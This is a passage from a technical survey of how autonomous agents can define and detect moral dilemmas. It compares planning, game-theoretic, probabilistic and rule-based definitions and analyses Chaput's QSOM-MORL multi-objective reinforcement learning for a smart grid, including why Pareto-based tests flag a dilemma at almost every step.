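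A fuller version of the definition requires at least two decisions, each unsatisfactory either by its nature or by its consequences. This excludes cases where the agent has no choice and identifies what is wrong with each option. Both of the drone's decisions are good by nature but unsatisfactory by their consequences. If an agent could save someone only by lying, lying would be bad by nature and not lying would be bad by its consequences.

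### When no plan satisfies every value

Judging decisions one at a time can make two duties look incompatible even when the agent could fulfil one after the other. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by judging whole plans. They write each value as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For example, G¬dangerous means the agent never does anything dangerous.

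A moral problem consists of a set of values Ω, a description γ of what each action does, and a starting state s₀. The problem is a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies every value in Ω.

One example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds someone blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot's two values are never to be dangerous and never to be annoying, and its two goals are to arrive and to arrive without delay.

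Far from the theatre, asking satisfies every formula except arriving without delay, and using the horn satisfies every formula except never being annoying. No plan satisfies all four formulas, so this is a conflict if the goals count as values. Without the goals there would be no conflict, since asking satisfies both values. Grandi and colleagues deliberately call any such clash a "moral conflict", even if some of the values have nothing to do with morality.

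The robot can repair a conflict by dropping formulas until it can satisfy the rest together, and it should drop no more than necessary. This can mean either that it can't restore a dropped formula without losing another, or that no other repair keeps more formulas. Far from the theatre, both plans keep three of the four formulas and are minimal in both senses. Near the theatre, asking still keeps three, but using the horn keeps only the two goals. Using the horn is still minimal in the first sense, because the robot can't restore either dropped formula without giving up its prompt arrival, but it isn't minimal in the second, because asking keeps more.

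Neither sense accounts for how important each value is. If a robot can't satisfy both "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", dropping either one is a minimal repair. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort values into ranks and consult a lower rank only to break ties in the ranks above it. The delivery robot normally ranks its goals last, so it asks. For an urgent delivery, the designer can rank the goals above not being annoying, so the robot sounds its horn. Near the theatre, it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because avoiding danger still ranks highest.

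A single value can produce a conflict under this definition. Suppose the horn is broken and the robot's only value is to arrive without delay. No plan satisfies that value, so no plan satisfies every value in the set. Grandi and colleagues use this in one of their proofs, which turns a planning problem with one goal into a moral problem with one value, so that an unreachable goal becomes a moral conflict. A user therefore can't tell from the definition whether giving up another value would help.

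The same proof shows that detecting a conflict is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves it efficiently in general. But comparing two given plans is easy, so an agent may be able to explain why it preferred one plan to another even if it can't tell whether some plan would have satisfied everything required of it.

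### Self-interest against a moral value

The blood robot's conflict was partly between its values and its goals. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) defines a dilemma as this kind of conflict. The paper uses Markov games, in which several agents act in a shared environment and each receives its own rewards. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

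One approach represents a moral value by a set of norms, with penalties for breaking them, and a function that scores how praiseworthy each action is. A policy is ethically aligned if it breaks no norms and earns as much praise as possible. In a sequential moral dilemma, agents that each pursue their own interests can end up in an equilibrium that is not ethically aligned.

In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' public civility game, two agents come across a piece of garbage in the street. A norm forbids throwing it at the other agent, and taking it to the wastebasket is praiseworthy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that throwing it earns an agent 3 and using the wastebasket earns 1, whatever the other agent does. Two self-interested agents will both throw garbage. With a penalty of 5 for breaking the norm and a reward of 2 for the praiseworthy action, throwing earns 3 − 5 = −2 and using the wastebasket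 earns 1 + 2 = 3, so even a self-interested agent will use the wastebasket. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues propose this kind of solution.

It would not help Antigone, who has two conflicting duties. The agent in the civility game has no duty to throw garbage. It has a clearly right action and an incentive to avoid it, so it has no reason to ask a person what to do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come closer to a philosopher's dilemma when they note that some games have no ethically aligned policy at all. Their simplest example is a game with one state, where the only action breaks a norm.

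The boundary between interests and values depends partly on the designer. In Chaput's smart grid, a building's own comfort counts as a moral value, so a clash between comfort and ecology is a conflict between moral values. A designer who treated comfort as the agent's private interest would describe the same clash as a temptation to use too much energy.

### When any policy could lead to regret

The definitions so far assume that the effects of actions are known. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) handles uncertain effects by adapting hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent considers each possible outcome of its policy and checks whether it would then regret the choice. An outcome is open to objection under a moral theory only if another policy could have led to a better outcome and also looked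 better in advance, so bad luck alone is not grounds for regret.

The non-acceptability of a policy π adds up these objections:

N(π) = Σ P(h) × (number of objections to h)

h ranges over the possible histories of the policy, meaning the ways it could turn out, and P(h) is the probability of h. The agent is in a dilemma if no policy scores 0. In that case, it picks a policy with the lowest score.

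In the example, Hal has lost his insulin and may die before his next delivery, which is two hours away. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16 and dies with probability 0.84. Stealing the insulin has four possible results:

| Result of stealing | Probability | Utility |
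|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.1 | −20 |

The expected utility of stealing is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5, while that of waiting is 0.84 × −10 = −8.4. For brevity, the calculation omits the policy of waiting for an hour and then stealing.

If utilitarianism is the only theory, stealing scores 0 because it looked better in advance. Waiting scores 0.84 because, whenever Hal dies, stealing could have produced one better outcome, in which both live. Hal should steal and is not in a dilemma.

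Suppose a second theory, ranked equally with utilitarianism, forbids stealing. There is then an objection to every outcome of stealing, including the one where both live. Stealing therefore leads to regret with probability 1 and waiting with probability 0.84. Neither is 0, so Hal is in a dilemma, and the procedure selects waiting. Ranking one theory above the other removes the dilemma. If utilitarianism ranks higher, it blocks the objection to stealing, and if the ban on stealing ranks higher, it blocks the objection to waiting.

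Kolker and colleagues describe non-acceptability as a probability, but their formula can give more than 1 because it also counts objections. Waiting has three possible histories: Hal survives, dies in the first hour or dies in the second. The theory against stealing yields an objection from each of these, so the formula gives stealing a score of 3. This doesn't change the choice here, but the score is hard to interpret if it rises when a designer divides outcomes more finely.

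They also tested a longer version of the story, with 200 minutes until the delivery and a risk that someone catches Hal. When Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare were equally ranked theories, the agent stole the insulin and its policy scored 0.109. Ranking either person's welfare first lowered the score to 0. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised it to 0.237. The score was 0.147 under a rule that permitted stealing with compensation, but that run also ranked Carla's welfare lower, so compensation may not explain the whole difference.

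With equally ranked theories like those in the example, a policy scores 0 exactly when it is best according to all of them. This makes non-acceptability a version of "no best option". A single theory can therefore never produce a dilemma, because some policy is always best under it. If Hal were certain to die whatever he did, there would be no dilemma under utilitarianism alone. By contrast, a robot with one unreachable value is in a moral conflict under Grandi and colleagues' definition.

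### Two rules on a bridge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, return to requirements that the agent either meets or breaks. Their agent has to carry a package over a narrow bridge, where it may push people into the water if it walks into them. It has two default rules, meaning rules that apply unless something defeats them:

- if someone is on the bridge, wait
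- if someone is drowning, rescue them

The agent can usually follow both rules, but they conflict if someone is drowning while another person is blocking the way across the bridge. The agent detects the conflict by listing the next steps that would begin to carry out each rule. Rescuing requires moving south, onto the bridge. Waiting allows the agent to move east, west or north, stay where it is, or pull someone out of the water beside it. The rules conflict because the two lists have no step in common.

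If neither rule has priority, the agent picks one at random. Suppose it waits and the drowning person dies. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, then tells the agent that it should have attempted a rescue. The agent records that rescuing takes priority over waiting, and it attempts a rescue the next time the two rules conflict.

Baum and colleagues use "dilemma" in a weak sense, to mean a conflict between moral requirements, and don't claim that every available action is wrong. The test compares only the next step. If two duties both began with a move south and then led in opposite directions, the agent wouldn't detect the conflict until the paths separated. Grandi and colleagues' definition covers whole plans, so it would count this as a conflict from the start.

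In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) builds a first working version of the agent and replaces the duty to wait with a duty not to push anyone off the bridge. She suggests that an agent that has learned to put rescue first is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Many people would disagree, since the person it pushes could drown too. Whether the priority is right depends on the feedback the agent learned it from.

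### Comparing the definitions

The questions at the end of the previous section show how far these definitions differ.

| Definition | Can the agent meet each requirement alone? | Is it impossible to meet them all? | Does neither override the other? | Is something of moral weight at stake on each side? | Whose standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision overrides a principle | Not required | Required | Not required | Required | The designer's |
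| No plan satisfies every value | Not required | Required | Not required; ranks matter only for the repair | Not required | The designer's |
| Self-interest leads away from a moral value | Not required | Not required | No, the moral value should win | Only on one side | Society's, as the designer models it |
| Every policy has non-acceptability above 0 | Yes, since each theory has a best policy | Required | Required | Depends on the theories | The stakeholders' |
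| Default rules clash | Required, since the agent drops duties it can't carry out | Required for the next step | Required | Required | The moral judge's |

The bridge agent comes closest to the standard philosophical definition, because it has no choice to make when one duty has an established priority over another or is impossible to carry out. But its test requires designers to list in advance the steps that carry out each duty in each state. Nobody could write such a list for an agent that makes continuous choices.

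### What fails when choices are continuous

These definitions work poorly for the heating dial, where more comfort always means more ecological harm. A formula such as "the house is always comfortable" is either true or false, so somebody has to choose a cut-off for what counts as comfortable. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that an agent satisfies by degrees.

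Ranking values makes this worse. In the drone case, any harm to people outweighs any loss of goods, a ranking that Bonnemains and colleagues themselves consider questionable. An agent that ranked comfort above ecology in this way would always turn the dial to full power, even though the last quarter of the range adds little comfort and does much harm to ecology.

Non-acceptability can use numerical scores, but it fails on the dial for a different reason. Take the five settings 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and let ecology and comfort be two equally ranked theories. Each setting receives one objection on behalf of ecology for every lower setting and one on behalf of comfort for every higher setting. Every setting therefore receives four objections, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them. With 1,001 settings, each would receive 1,000 objections. If the agent counted only the probability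 of regret under each theory, settings 0 and 1 would score 1 and all the others would score 2. The agent would then turn the heating off or up to full power, and never choose 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both values.

Most of these definitions also require the agent to show that no suitable action exists, which it cannot do by checking only a sample of actions. Suppose a resident demands at least 0.7 on both values and the agent tries the settings 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Setting 0.4 reaches only 0.64 on comfort, 0.6 reaches only 0.64 on ecology, and the others do worse on one value or the other. The agent would report a dilemma, even though settings close to 0.5 meet both demands. Trying more settings would solve the problem here, but not for a household in the smart grid, which sets six quantities at once.

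The situations in the smart grid can't be listed either, because a building will almost never receive exactly the same 11 observations twice. The longer insulin story has only 286 combinations of state and time, so Kolker and colleagues' planner can store its results for each one. Labels such as "someone is drowning" help the bridge agent apply its rules in new places, but a label such as "energy is short" would need another cut-off. The smart grid agent has to use its experience of similar situations to estimate how well an action would serve each value, and small errors can change the verdict. For example, setting 0.5 has an actual comfort score of 0.75, but an agent that estimated 0.69 would reject it for a resident who demands 0.7.

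## Learning a separate estimate for each moral value

A wrong estimate can make an agent reject an acceptable action, as with the heating dial at 0.5, or make a poor action seem comparable to a good one. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, Chaput describes an agent with two moral values that has tried one action many times and estimates its worth at (0.8, 0.7). It has tried another action only once and estimates it at (1, 0.3). Neither action dominates the other, so the agent seems to face a choice between the values. But the single trial may have been lucky. If three more trials brought 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 on the first value, the average would fall from 1 to 0.75. The second action's estimate would then be (0.75, 0.3), worse than the first action's on both values, and the agent would have no reason to ask anyone.

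An agent that asked its user after that single trial would waste the user's time, because the answer would probably not apply once the estimates had changed. Averaging the two values would avoid the question but would also hide any real trade-off.

Too few trials can also make a good action look bad. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and there are no future rewards. An action that always gives a reward of 0.8 has a Q-value of about 0.33 after five trials, while an action that always gives 0.5 has a Q-value of about 0.50 after fifty. The worse action looks better only because the agent has updated its estimate more often. To detect dilemmas, an agent therefore needs comparable evidence for each action as well as a separate estimate for each moral value.

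### From continuous numbers to a table

Chaput's QSOM-MORL algorithm learns these estimates. It extends QSOM, which Chaput and colleagues designed for agents with a single reward. QSOM-MORL has two phases. In the learning phase, which Chaput calls the bootstrap phase, the agent tries actions and estimates their Q-values. It doesn't have to behave well yet, so it can explore at every step. In the deployment phase, it stops learning and uses the estimates to detect dilemmas.

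The simplest way to store Q-values is a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. In a continuous domain, the table would need infinitely many rows and columns, and the agent would hardly ever try the same action in the same situation twice.

QSOM gets around this with self-organising maps. A self-organising map is a grid with a fixed number of nodes, each of which stores a prototype, a typical example of the data. In the smart grid, one map holds prototypes of situations, with 11 numbers each, and another holds prototypes of actions, with six numbers each. When an observation arrives, the agent finds the closest situation prototype and uses its row of the table. The agent then moves that prototype a little towards the observation. It moves neighbouring prototypes less and distant ones hardly at all:

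new prototype = old prototype + θα (observation − old prototype)

Here α is a learning rate, and θ gets smaller with distance from the closest node. If the battery charge is 0.40 in a prototype and 0.50 in the observation, and θα = 0.2, the prototype's value moves to 0.42. Over time, the prototypes gather around the building's most common kinds of situation.

One of Chaput's experiments used 144 situation prototypes and nine action prototypes, which gives a table of 1,296 entries. QSOM stores one Q-value in each entry, while QSOM-MORL stores one for each of the four moral values, or 5,184 in all. Chaput and colleagues prefer a table to a deep neural network because they can read and compare the Q-values directly.

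Grouping situations can hide failures, because all the situations with the same prototype share their Q-values. Suppose an action is worth (0.9, 0.3) in half of them and (0.3, 0.9) in the other half. The table will hold roughly (0.6, 0.6). A user who demands 0.5 on both values would then never be alerted, even though the action falls short on one of them every time. Keeping the values separate stops a high score on one value from making up for a low score on another, but high and low scores on the same value can still average out across situations.

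### Five exploration profiles

The agent also has to improve its action prototypes. It adds random noise to the six numbers of an action, tries the result, and moves the prototype towards the noisy version if that version does better. With a single reward, "better" means that the reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next situation exceeds the Q-value of the original action. With four rewards, the noisy version may do better on some moral values and worse on others.

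QSOM-MORL uses weights to make this comparison, but one set of weights would favour one kind of compromise. Chaput therefore uses five sets, which he calls exploration profiles. A generalist profile gives each of the four values a weight of 0.25. Each of the other four profiles specialises in one value, with a weight of 0.9 for that value and about 0.033 for each of the rest. A profile with weights ρ keeps the noisy version if

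ρ · r + γ max [ρ · Q(s′, a′)] > ρ · Q(s, a)

where the dot stands for a weighted sum over the moral values. (The published paper prints "argmax" here, which would give the index of the best next action instead of its value. The thesis has "max".)

Suppose an action has Q-values of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a noisy version of it earns rewards of (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). If we ignore future rewards, the generalist's weighted sum falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so it rejects the change. The specialist in the first value keeps the change because its sum rises from 0.5 to 0.84. An agent with only the generalist profile would never learn this action, even though a user who cared most about the first value might want it.

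The low weights that specialists give to some values also matter. In Chaput's example, an action has Q-values of (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and a noisy version of it has (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The noisy version is clearly better, but a specialist that gave the last three values no weight would score the two equally. With weights of 0.033 on those values, the weighted sum rises from 0.75 to 0.76.

Chaput and colleagues also claim that, because these weights are so low, gains on the other values cannot make up for a loss on the specialist's own value, but this is true only of larger losses. For example, a version worth (0.78, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) would score 0.762 and replace the original, despite doing slightly worse on the first value. Even raising the other three values from 0 to 1 would offset a loss of at most 0.11.

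A more serious problem is that weights can steer the search away from compromises. If three possible actions are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), none dominates another, but no pair of weights ranks the third one first. Yet the third is the only acceptable action for a user who demands at least 0.35 on both values. Chaput acknowledges that five hand-picked profiles may leave gaps. He suggests replacing them with some form of artificial curiosity, which would send the agent to unexplored parts of the action space.

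Each profile has its own two maps and table. In Chaput's experiment, five agents learned one profile each in a neighbourhood with 20 households, five offices and a school, which were learning with ordinary QSOM. He then merged the profiles, so a deployed agent compares 5 × 9 = 45 actions in every situation.

To check what the profiles had learned, Chaput and colleagues drew 20 random sets of weights and had one agent follow each for 10,000 steps. The agents found different trade-offs. For example, one averaged about 0.8 on well-being and affordability but only about 0.4 on equity. But every agent scored around 0.2 on environmental sustainability. The hypervolume, which is the share of all possible score combinations that at least one agent matched or beat on every value, was 0.103 out of 1. Scores of 0.2 on one value keep the hypervolume below about 0.2 regardless of the others, so the environmental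 scores account for much of the low figure. Chaput and colleagues conclude that the exploration could have been better.

### Giving every action a fair trial

Chaput first had the agents choose actions at random during the learning phase, expecting them to try each action about equally often, but the number of trials still varied too much. Within a situation, the standard deviation of the number of trials per action ranged from 0.7 to 6.6, averaging 2.4, and was highest in the situations that the agents visited most.

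Chaput then had the agents count their trials and always choose the action they had tried least in the current situation. The average standard deviation fell to 0.4, and the highest was 0.5. Under this rule, the counts within a situation can never differ by more than one, because an agent doesn't repeat an action until it has tried every other action as many times. The first version always broke ties in favour of the lowest-numbered action, so he proposed choosing at random among the least-tried actions.

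Equal counts don't guarantee enough evidence. Chaput and colleagues used a learning phase of 10,000 steps, which averages fewer than eight trials for each of the table's 1,296 entries, and rare situations get fewer. An agent that had tried each of nine actions once would have equal counts but could still make the mistake in the (1, 0.3) example.

The rule also evens out trials only within one situation of one profile. A deployed agent compares actions from all five profiles, each of which groups situations differently. The agent may have visited one profile's version of the current situation hundreds of times and another's only twenty. The neighbouring buildings were learning too, so early trials measured how well an action worked before those buildings changed their behaviour. An agent could reduce these problems by storing how uncertain each estimate is and not reporting a conflict that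 might disappear with a few more trials. Chaput suggests tracking uncertainty for agents that keep learning after deployment, but QSOM-MORL doesn't do this.

### What a Q-value assumes about later behaviour

A Q-value includes future rewards, so it depends on what the agent will do next. With a single reward, the usual assumption is that the agent will take the action with the highest Q-value. With several rewards there may be no such action, so QSOM-MORL assumes that the agent will follow the weights of the profile. For each moral value k, the update is

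Q_k(s, a) ← α [ r_k + γ Q_k(s′, a*) ] + (1 − α) Q_k(s, a)

where a* is the action in the next situation with the highest weighted sum under the profile's weights. Using the same a* for every value is sensible. If the agent took the maximum separately for each value, it could count on excellent comfort from one later action and excellent ecology from another, although it can only take one of them.

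But the resulting estimates differ between profiles even when the action and its rewards are the same. Suppose an action brings 0.5 on both comfort and ecology now. In the next situation, which is the last, the agent can choose between actions worth (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9). With γ = 0.9, the estimates settle at these values:

| Profile's weights for comfort and ecology | Next action the profile assumes | Q-values of the current action |
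|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.9, 0.2) | (1.31, 0.68) |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.7, 0.7) | (1.13, 1.13) |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.68, 1.31) |

If a user demands at least 1 on both values, the action is acceptable by the generalist's estimates but not by either specialist's. (QSOM-MORL applies its thresholds to ratios instead of raw Q-values, but the same problem arises.) Suppose only the comfort specialist has discovered this action, and no other action is acceptable. The agent will report a dilemma, although it could meet both demands by choosing the compromise at the next step. The generalist's estimates can also mislead. They show no dilemma now, but if the user later chooses comfort over ecology, the agent will end up with 0.68 on ecology.

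Once deployed, the agent stops using these weights and takes the acceptable action with the highest sum of Q-values or, in a dilemma, the action that the user has chosen. Chaput says his profiles only guide exploration and never choose an action, which he considers a crucial difference from other methods. That is true after deployment, but the weights still affect the Q-values that the agent uses to decide whether it is in a dilemma.

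The problem is smaller when γ is low, because later rewards then count for less, but such an agent would be bad at planning when to use its battery. Engineers could also re-estimate the Q-values under the rule the deployed agent will follow. But that rule itself depends on the estimates and on what the user will choose, so they might have to repeat this several times. At the least, an agent that reports a dilemma should be able to tell its user which later behaviour it has assumed.

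### Where the rewards come from

QSOM-MORL needs a separate reward for each moral value to learn separate estimates. In the smart grid, these rewards come from hand-written judges, small programs that each score the agents' behaviour on one moral value using a graph of arguments. Chaput took the judges from an earlier system that combined their scores into one number, and changed them to send the four scores separately. An engineer who disagrees with a judgement can look up the arguments behind it. But the quality of the judgements depends on the judges' rules, which the designers have to write in advance.

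Another approach is to learn the rewards from people. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learn a separate reward function from each of several experts' demonstrations. To put the functions on a similar scale, they divide each by the total reward that an agent imitating that expert would earn. They then ask a person to compare pairs of behaviours, and use the answers to learn how much weight to give each function. In one simulation, an agent could operate a fire extinguisher or rescue six people lost in a burning building. After ten comparisons it reliably saved everyone, but it needed 25 to match the stated preferences closely.

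MORAL has two drawbacks for detecting dilemmas. Each of its rewards corresponds to an expert, who may care about several values, so a conflict between two rewards need not be a conflict between two values. It also learns from demonstrations, which mostly show good behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward learned this way may identify the best behaviour but fail to evaluate anything worse. The agent most needs accurate scores in dilemmas, where none of the options is good.

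Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask people to compare two sequences of actions and judge which one serves a particular value better and which one they prefer overall. They use the answers about each value to train a reward function for that value, which everyone shares. They use the overall preferences to sort people into groups, each with its own weights for the values. This separates what a value means from how much it matters, on the assumption that people nearly agree on the meaning but differ on the importance.

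They tested the method on simulated people whose true rewards they knew. In a firefighting task with 15 simulated people, the learned rewards matched about 97 per cent of comparisons on professionalism and 95 per cent on proximity, which meant saving lives no matter what. The learned rewards were less accurate in a driving task with 28 simulated people, matching 89 per cent of comparisons on reaching the destination, 88 per cent on safety and 75 per cent on comfort. An agent that ranks one pair in four wrongly on comfort will often misjudge whether comfort conflicts with another value. Accuracy may be lower still with real people, who may be less consistent than simulated ones.

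Comparisons also don't show whether an option meets a threshold, which is a problem when the test for dilemmas uses thresholds. Both MORAL and the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one sequence to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 per cent, and so do totals of 12 and 11. Similarly, a person who judges one house to be warmer than another hasn't said whether either is warm enough. Someone would still have to supply that information, for example by marking some cases as acceptable and others as unacceptable.

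Developers of language models use similar comparisons to train reward models, programs that score a model's responses. Like a single reward, a single score hides trade-offs between values, so some researchers have looked for ways to keep several scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe one method that learns a reward for each of several goals and weights these rewards for each new user when the model generates a response. Another represents values as explicit constraints, but needs resource-intensive interactions to find out which constraints people want and which the model can satisfy. Other methods represent each user's tastes by a list of learned numbers, called an embedding. An embedding helps predict what a user will like, but if none of its numbers stands for a particular value, researchers can't use it to tell which values conflict.

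Scoring a single response is closer to the heating dial than to the smart grid, because there are no future rewards to estimate. When a model has to act over several steps, the score again depends on an assumption about later behaviour. Making the evidence comparable is also harder. QSOM-MORL can count how often it has tried each action, but a reward model also scores responses that people have never compared, and these will always be most of the responses a language model can produce.

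### The objection that rewards are not values

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that an agent could estimate every reward perfectly and still have little to do with morality. They discuss a toy problem called "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. The agent can act at once or ask someone first, and asking first earns the highest expected reward. The problem's designers treat this as evidence that reinforcement learning can find a sensible moral policy. Knoks and Slavkovik reply that the policy is moral only incidentally, because the agent follows it to maximise expected reward. Killing people can even earn a higher reward than baking, if the answer is that killing is ethical.

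They also object that a single reward allows an action to be good or bad in only one respect. Smoking a cigarette gives immediate pleasure but harms the smoker's health, and a single number can't represent both facts. In philosophy, reasons for and against an action usually come in different kinds, and it isn't obvious that anyone can add them up.

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) reach a similar conclusion from virtue ethics, the view that morality is mainly about character. They argue that a single reward hides trade-offs and encourages agents to pursue what the reward measures instead of what its designers care about. A virtuous agent would keep its good habits when its incentives or partners changed, so an agent that shares energy only because sharing currently earns a reward doesn't have a virtuous habit of sharing.

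Both papers accept that separate rewards answer part of this criticism. Knoks and Slavkovik think that a vector of rewards fits moral philosophy much better than a single reward because each entry can represent a different moral consideration. They still worry about systems that rank the values in a fixed order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same concern about ranked principles. QSOM-MORL largely avoids this problem because it has no fixed ranking and lets users settle different situations differently. Ghasemi and Crowley recommend rewards for several values, with a minimum threshold for each. They leave open whether an agent must eventually reduce all its ethical guidance to one number.

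The best reply to the rest of the objection is that an agent doesn't need to be moral to detect dilemmas, just as a smoke alarm doesn't need to care about fires to detect them. If the agent refers the right situations to a person, its reasons for behaving well in the others matter less. Chaput and colleagues treat the rewards as representing "ethical objectives" rather than whole moral values. An ethical objective covers only the aspects of a value that designers can specify. Even if nobody can define human dignity completely, designers can penalise an agent for killing someone, which clearly violates it.

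This reply works only if the rewards cover the aspects that matter. If the reward for dignity penalises only killing, the agent will detect no conflict when the easiest way to complete a task is to humiliate someone. Separate estimates don't help, because none of them includes the missing aspect.

Ghasemi and Crowley's concern about changing circumstances also applies to an agent that only detects dilemmas. QSOM-MORL stops learning when the deployment phase begins. If the price of electricity then doubles, the agent will keep judging affordability by the old prices, and may find no dilemma on an evening when the residents can no longer afford to heat the house. Chaput suggests returning to the learning phase at regular intervals. The agent would eventually learn the new prices, but until then it would miss dilemmas that its user had asked to hear about.

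## Testing whether one action is best on every value

An agent that has learned a separate Q-value for each moral value can check whether one of its actions is best on all of them. If so, it can take that action without anyone deciding which value matters more. Chaput's first test for dilemmas, in *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, uses this idea. He started from Bonnemains's definition, which requires every decision to be unsatisfactory. Q-values don't mark any action as unsatisfactory, so he had to decide what the word means for continuous scores. His version has two parts:

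- an action is unsatisfactory if another action has a higher Q-value on at least one moral value
- a situation is a dilemma if every available action is unsatisfactory

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions that score (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) on two values. Each action scores lower than the other on one value, so the user could regret either choice. Both actions are unsatisfactory, so the situation is a dilemma.

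### From the definition to the Pareto front

Under this definition, if we set exact ties aside, a situation with a finite list of actions is a dilemma exactly when its Pareto front has more than one action. If an action is satisfactory, no other action scores higher on any value, so it is at least as good as every other action on every value. Without exact ties, it dominates all the others and is alone on the front. Conversely, in a finite list, each action off the front is dominated by some action on it. If the front contains only one action, that action dominates all the others, so it is at least as good as they are on every value and is therefore satisfactory.

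The two tests can give different results when actions tie exactly. Suppose two actions both score (0.8, 0.8) and every other action scores lower on both values. Neither tied action is unsatisfactory, so there is no dilemma under the definition. But neither dominates the other, so a program that counts the actions on the front finds two and reports a dilemma. Learned Q-values hardly ever match exactly, so this rarely matters in practice.

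More importantly, the definition compares actions only with each other. An agent choosing between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05) is not in a dilemma, because the first action is best on both values, even though it serves both badly. An agent choosing between (0.9, 0.9) and (0.95, 0) is in a dilemma, because neither action is best on both values, although few users would want to be told about it.

### A dilemma every time

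In Chaput's first experiments, every situation had more than one action on the front, so an agent using this test would have asked its user what to do at every step. He gives three causes.

A tiny advantage on one value is enough to keep an action on the Pareto front. For example, an action that scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) on four values is clearly better than one that scores (0.900001, 0, 0, 0), but it doesn't dominate the second action because it scores a millionth lower on the first value.

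Researchers in multi-objective optimisation know this problem well. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (Zheng, Deng and Wang, 2025) examines "dominance-resistant solutions", which do very well on some objectives and very badly on others. It measures a solution's resistance by how rarely a randomly sampled alternative would dominate it. If four scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one random action in 10,000 would dominate (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but only one in a million would dominate (0.999999, 0, 0, 0). By this measure, the second action is a hundred times more resistant than the first, even though it gets the lowest possible score on three of the four objectives.

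The second cause is that the agent's exploration profiles specialise in different moral values, so the actions they find seldom dominate one another.

The third cause is the number of moral values, because each added value is another on which an action may not be best.

### Why better learning would not help

The test also fails even for the heating dial, which has only two values and no learning errors. Turning the dial up always increases comfort and worsens ecology, so no setting dominates another. Every setting from 0 to 1 is therefore on the front, and the test always classifies the choice as a dilemma.

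Under this test, two values can produce a dilemma even when they barely conflict. Suppose that on another dial ecology is 1 − (x − 0.50)² and comfort is 1 − (x − 0.51)². Ecology is highest at 0.50 and comfort at 0.51, so no setting is best on both. But setting 0.50 scores 1 on ecology and 0.9999 on comfort, so the conflict is too small to be worth asking about. A smooth trade-off counts as a dilemma under the test unless the same setting is best for every value.

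More thorough exploration can therefore make the test worse. If an agent had tried only setting 0.50 on this second dial, the test would detect no dilemma, but it would detect one after the agent discovered 0.51.

### The effect of more values

A simple model shows how quickly the problem grows with the number of values. Suppose an agent has n actions and m moral values, and that the scores are continuous and independent of one another. Some action is best on the first value. It has a 1/n chance of also being best on the second, and the same chance on each remaining value. The probability that one action is best on all of them is therefore

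1 / n^(m−1)

An agent in the smart grid compares 45 actions on four values, so the probability that one action is best on all four is 1 in 45³, or about 1 in 91,000. In a simulation of 10,000 steps, the agent would most likely never have such an action. Even an agent with two actions would find one of them best on all four values only one time in eight.

The expected size of the front takes a little more work. With two values, rank the actions from best to worst on the first. The action in place k is on the front if it beats the k − 1 actions above it on the second value, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number on the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 4.4 for 45 actions. With more values, the action in place k has to be undominated among the first k actions on the remaining m − 1 values. If F(n, m) is the expected size of the front, this gives

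F(n, m) = F(1, m−1)/1 + F(2, m−1)/2 + … + F(n, m−1)/n

where F(n, 1) = 1. Bai, Chao and colleagues (1998), in *On the Variance of the Number of Maxima in Random Vectors*, give an equivalent formula, which they trace to work by Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel in 1966. Chaput considers four moral values a lot already, but suggests trying 6, 8 or 10. For 45 actions the model gives these figures:

| Moral values | Chance that one action is best on all | Expected actions on the front, out of 45 |
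|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 45 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,025 | 10.5 |
| 4 | About 1 in 91,000 | 18.1 |
| 6 | About 1 in 185 million | 32.2 |
| 8 | About 1 in 370 billion | 40.2 |
| 10 | About 1 in 760 trillion | 43.5 |

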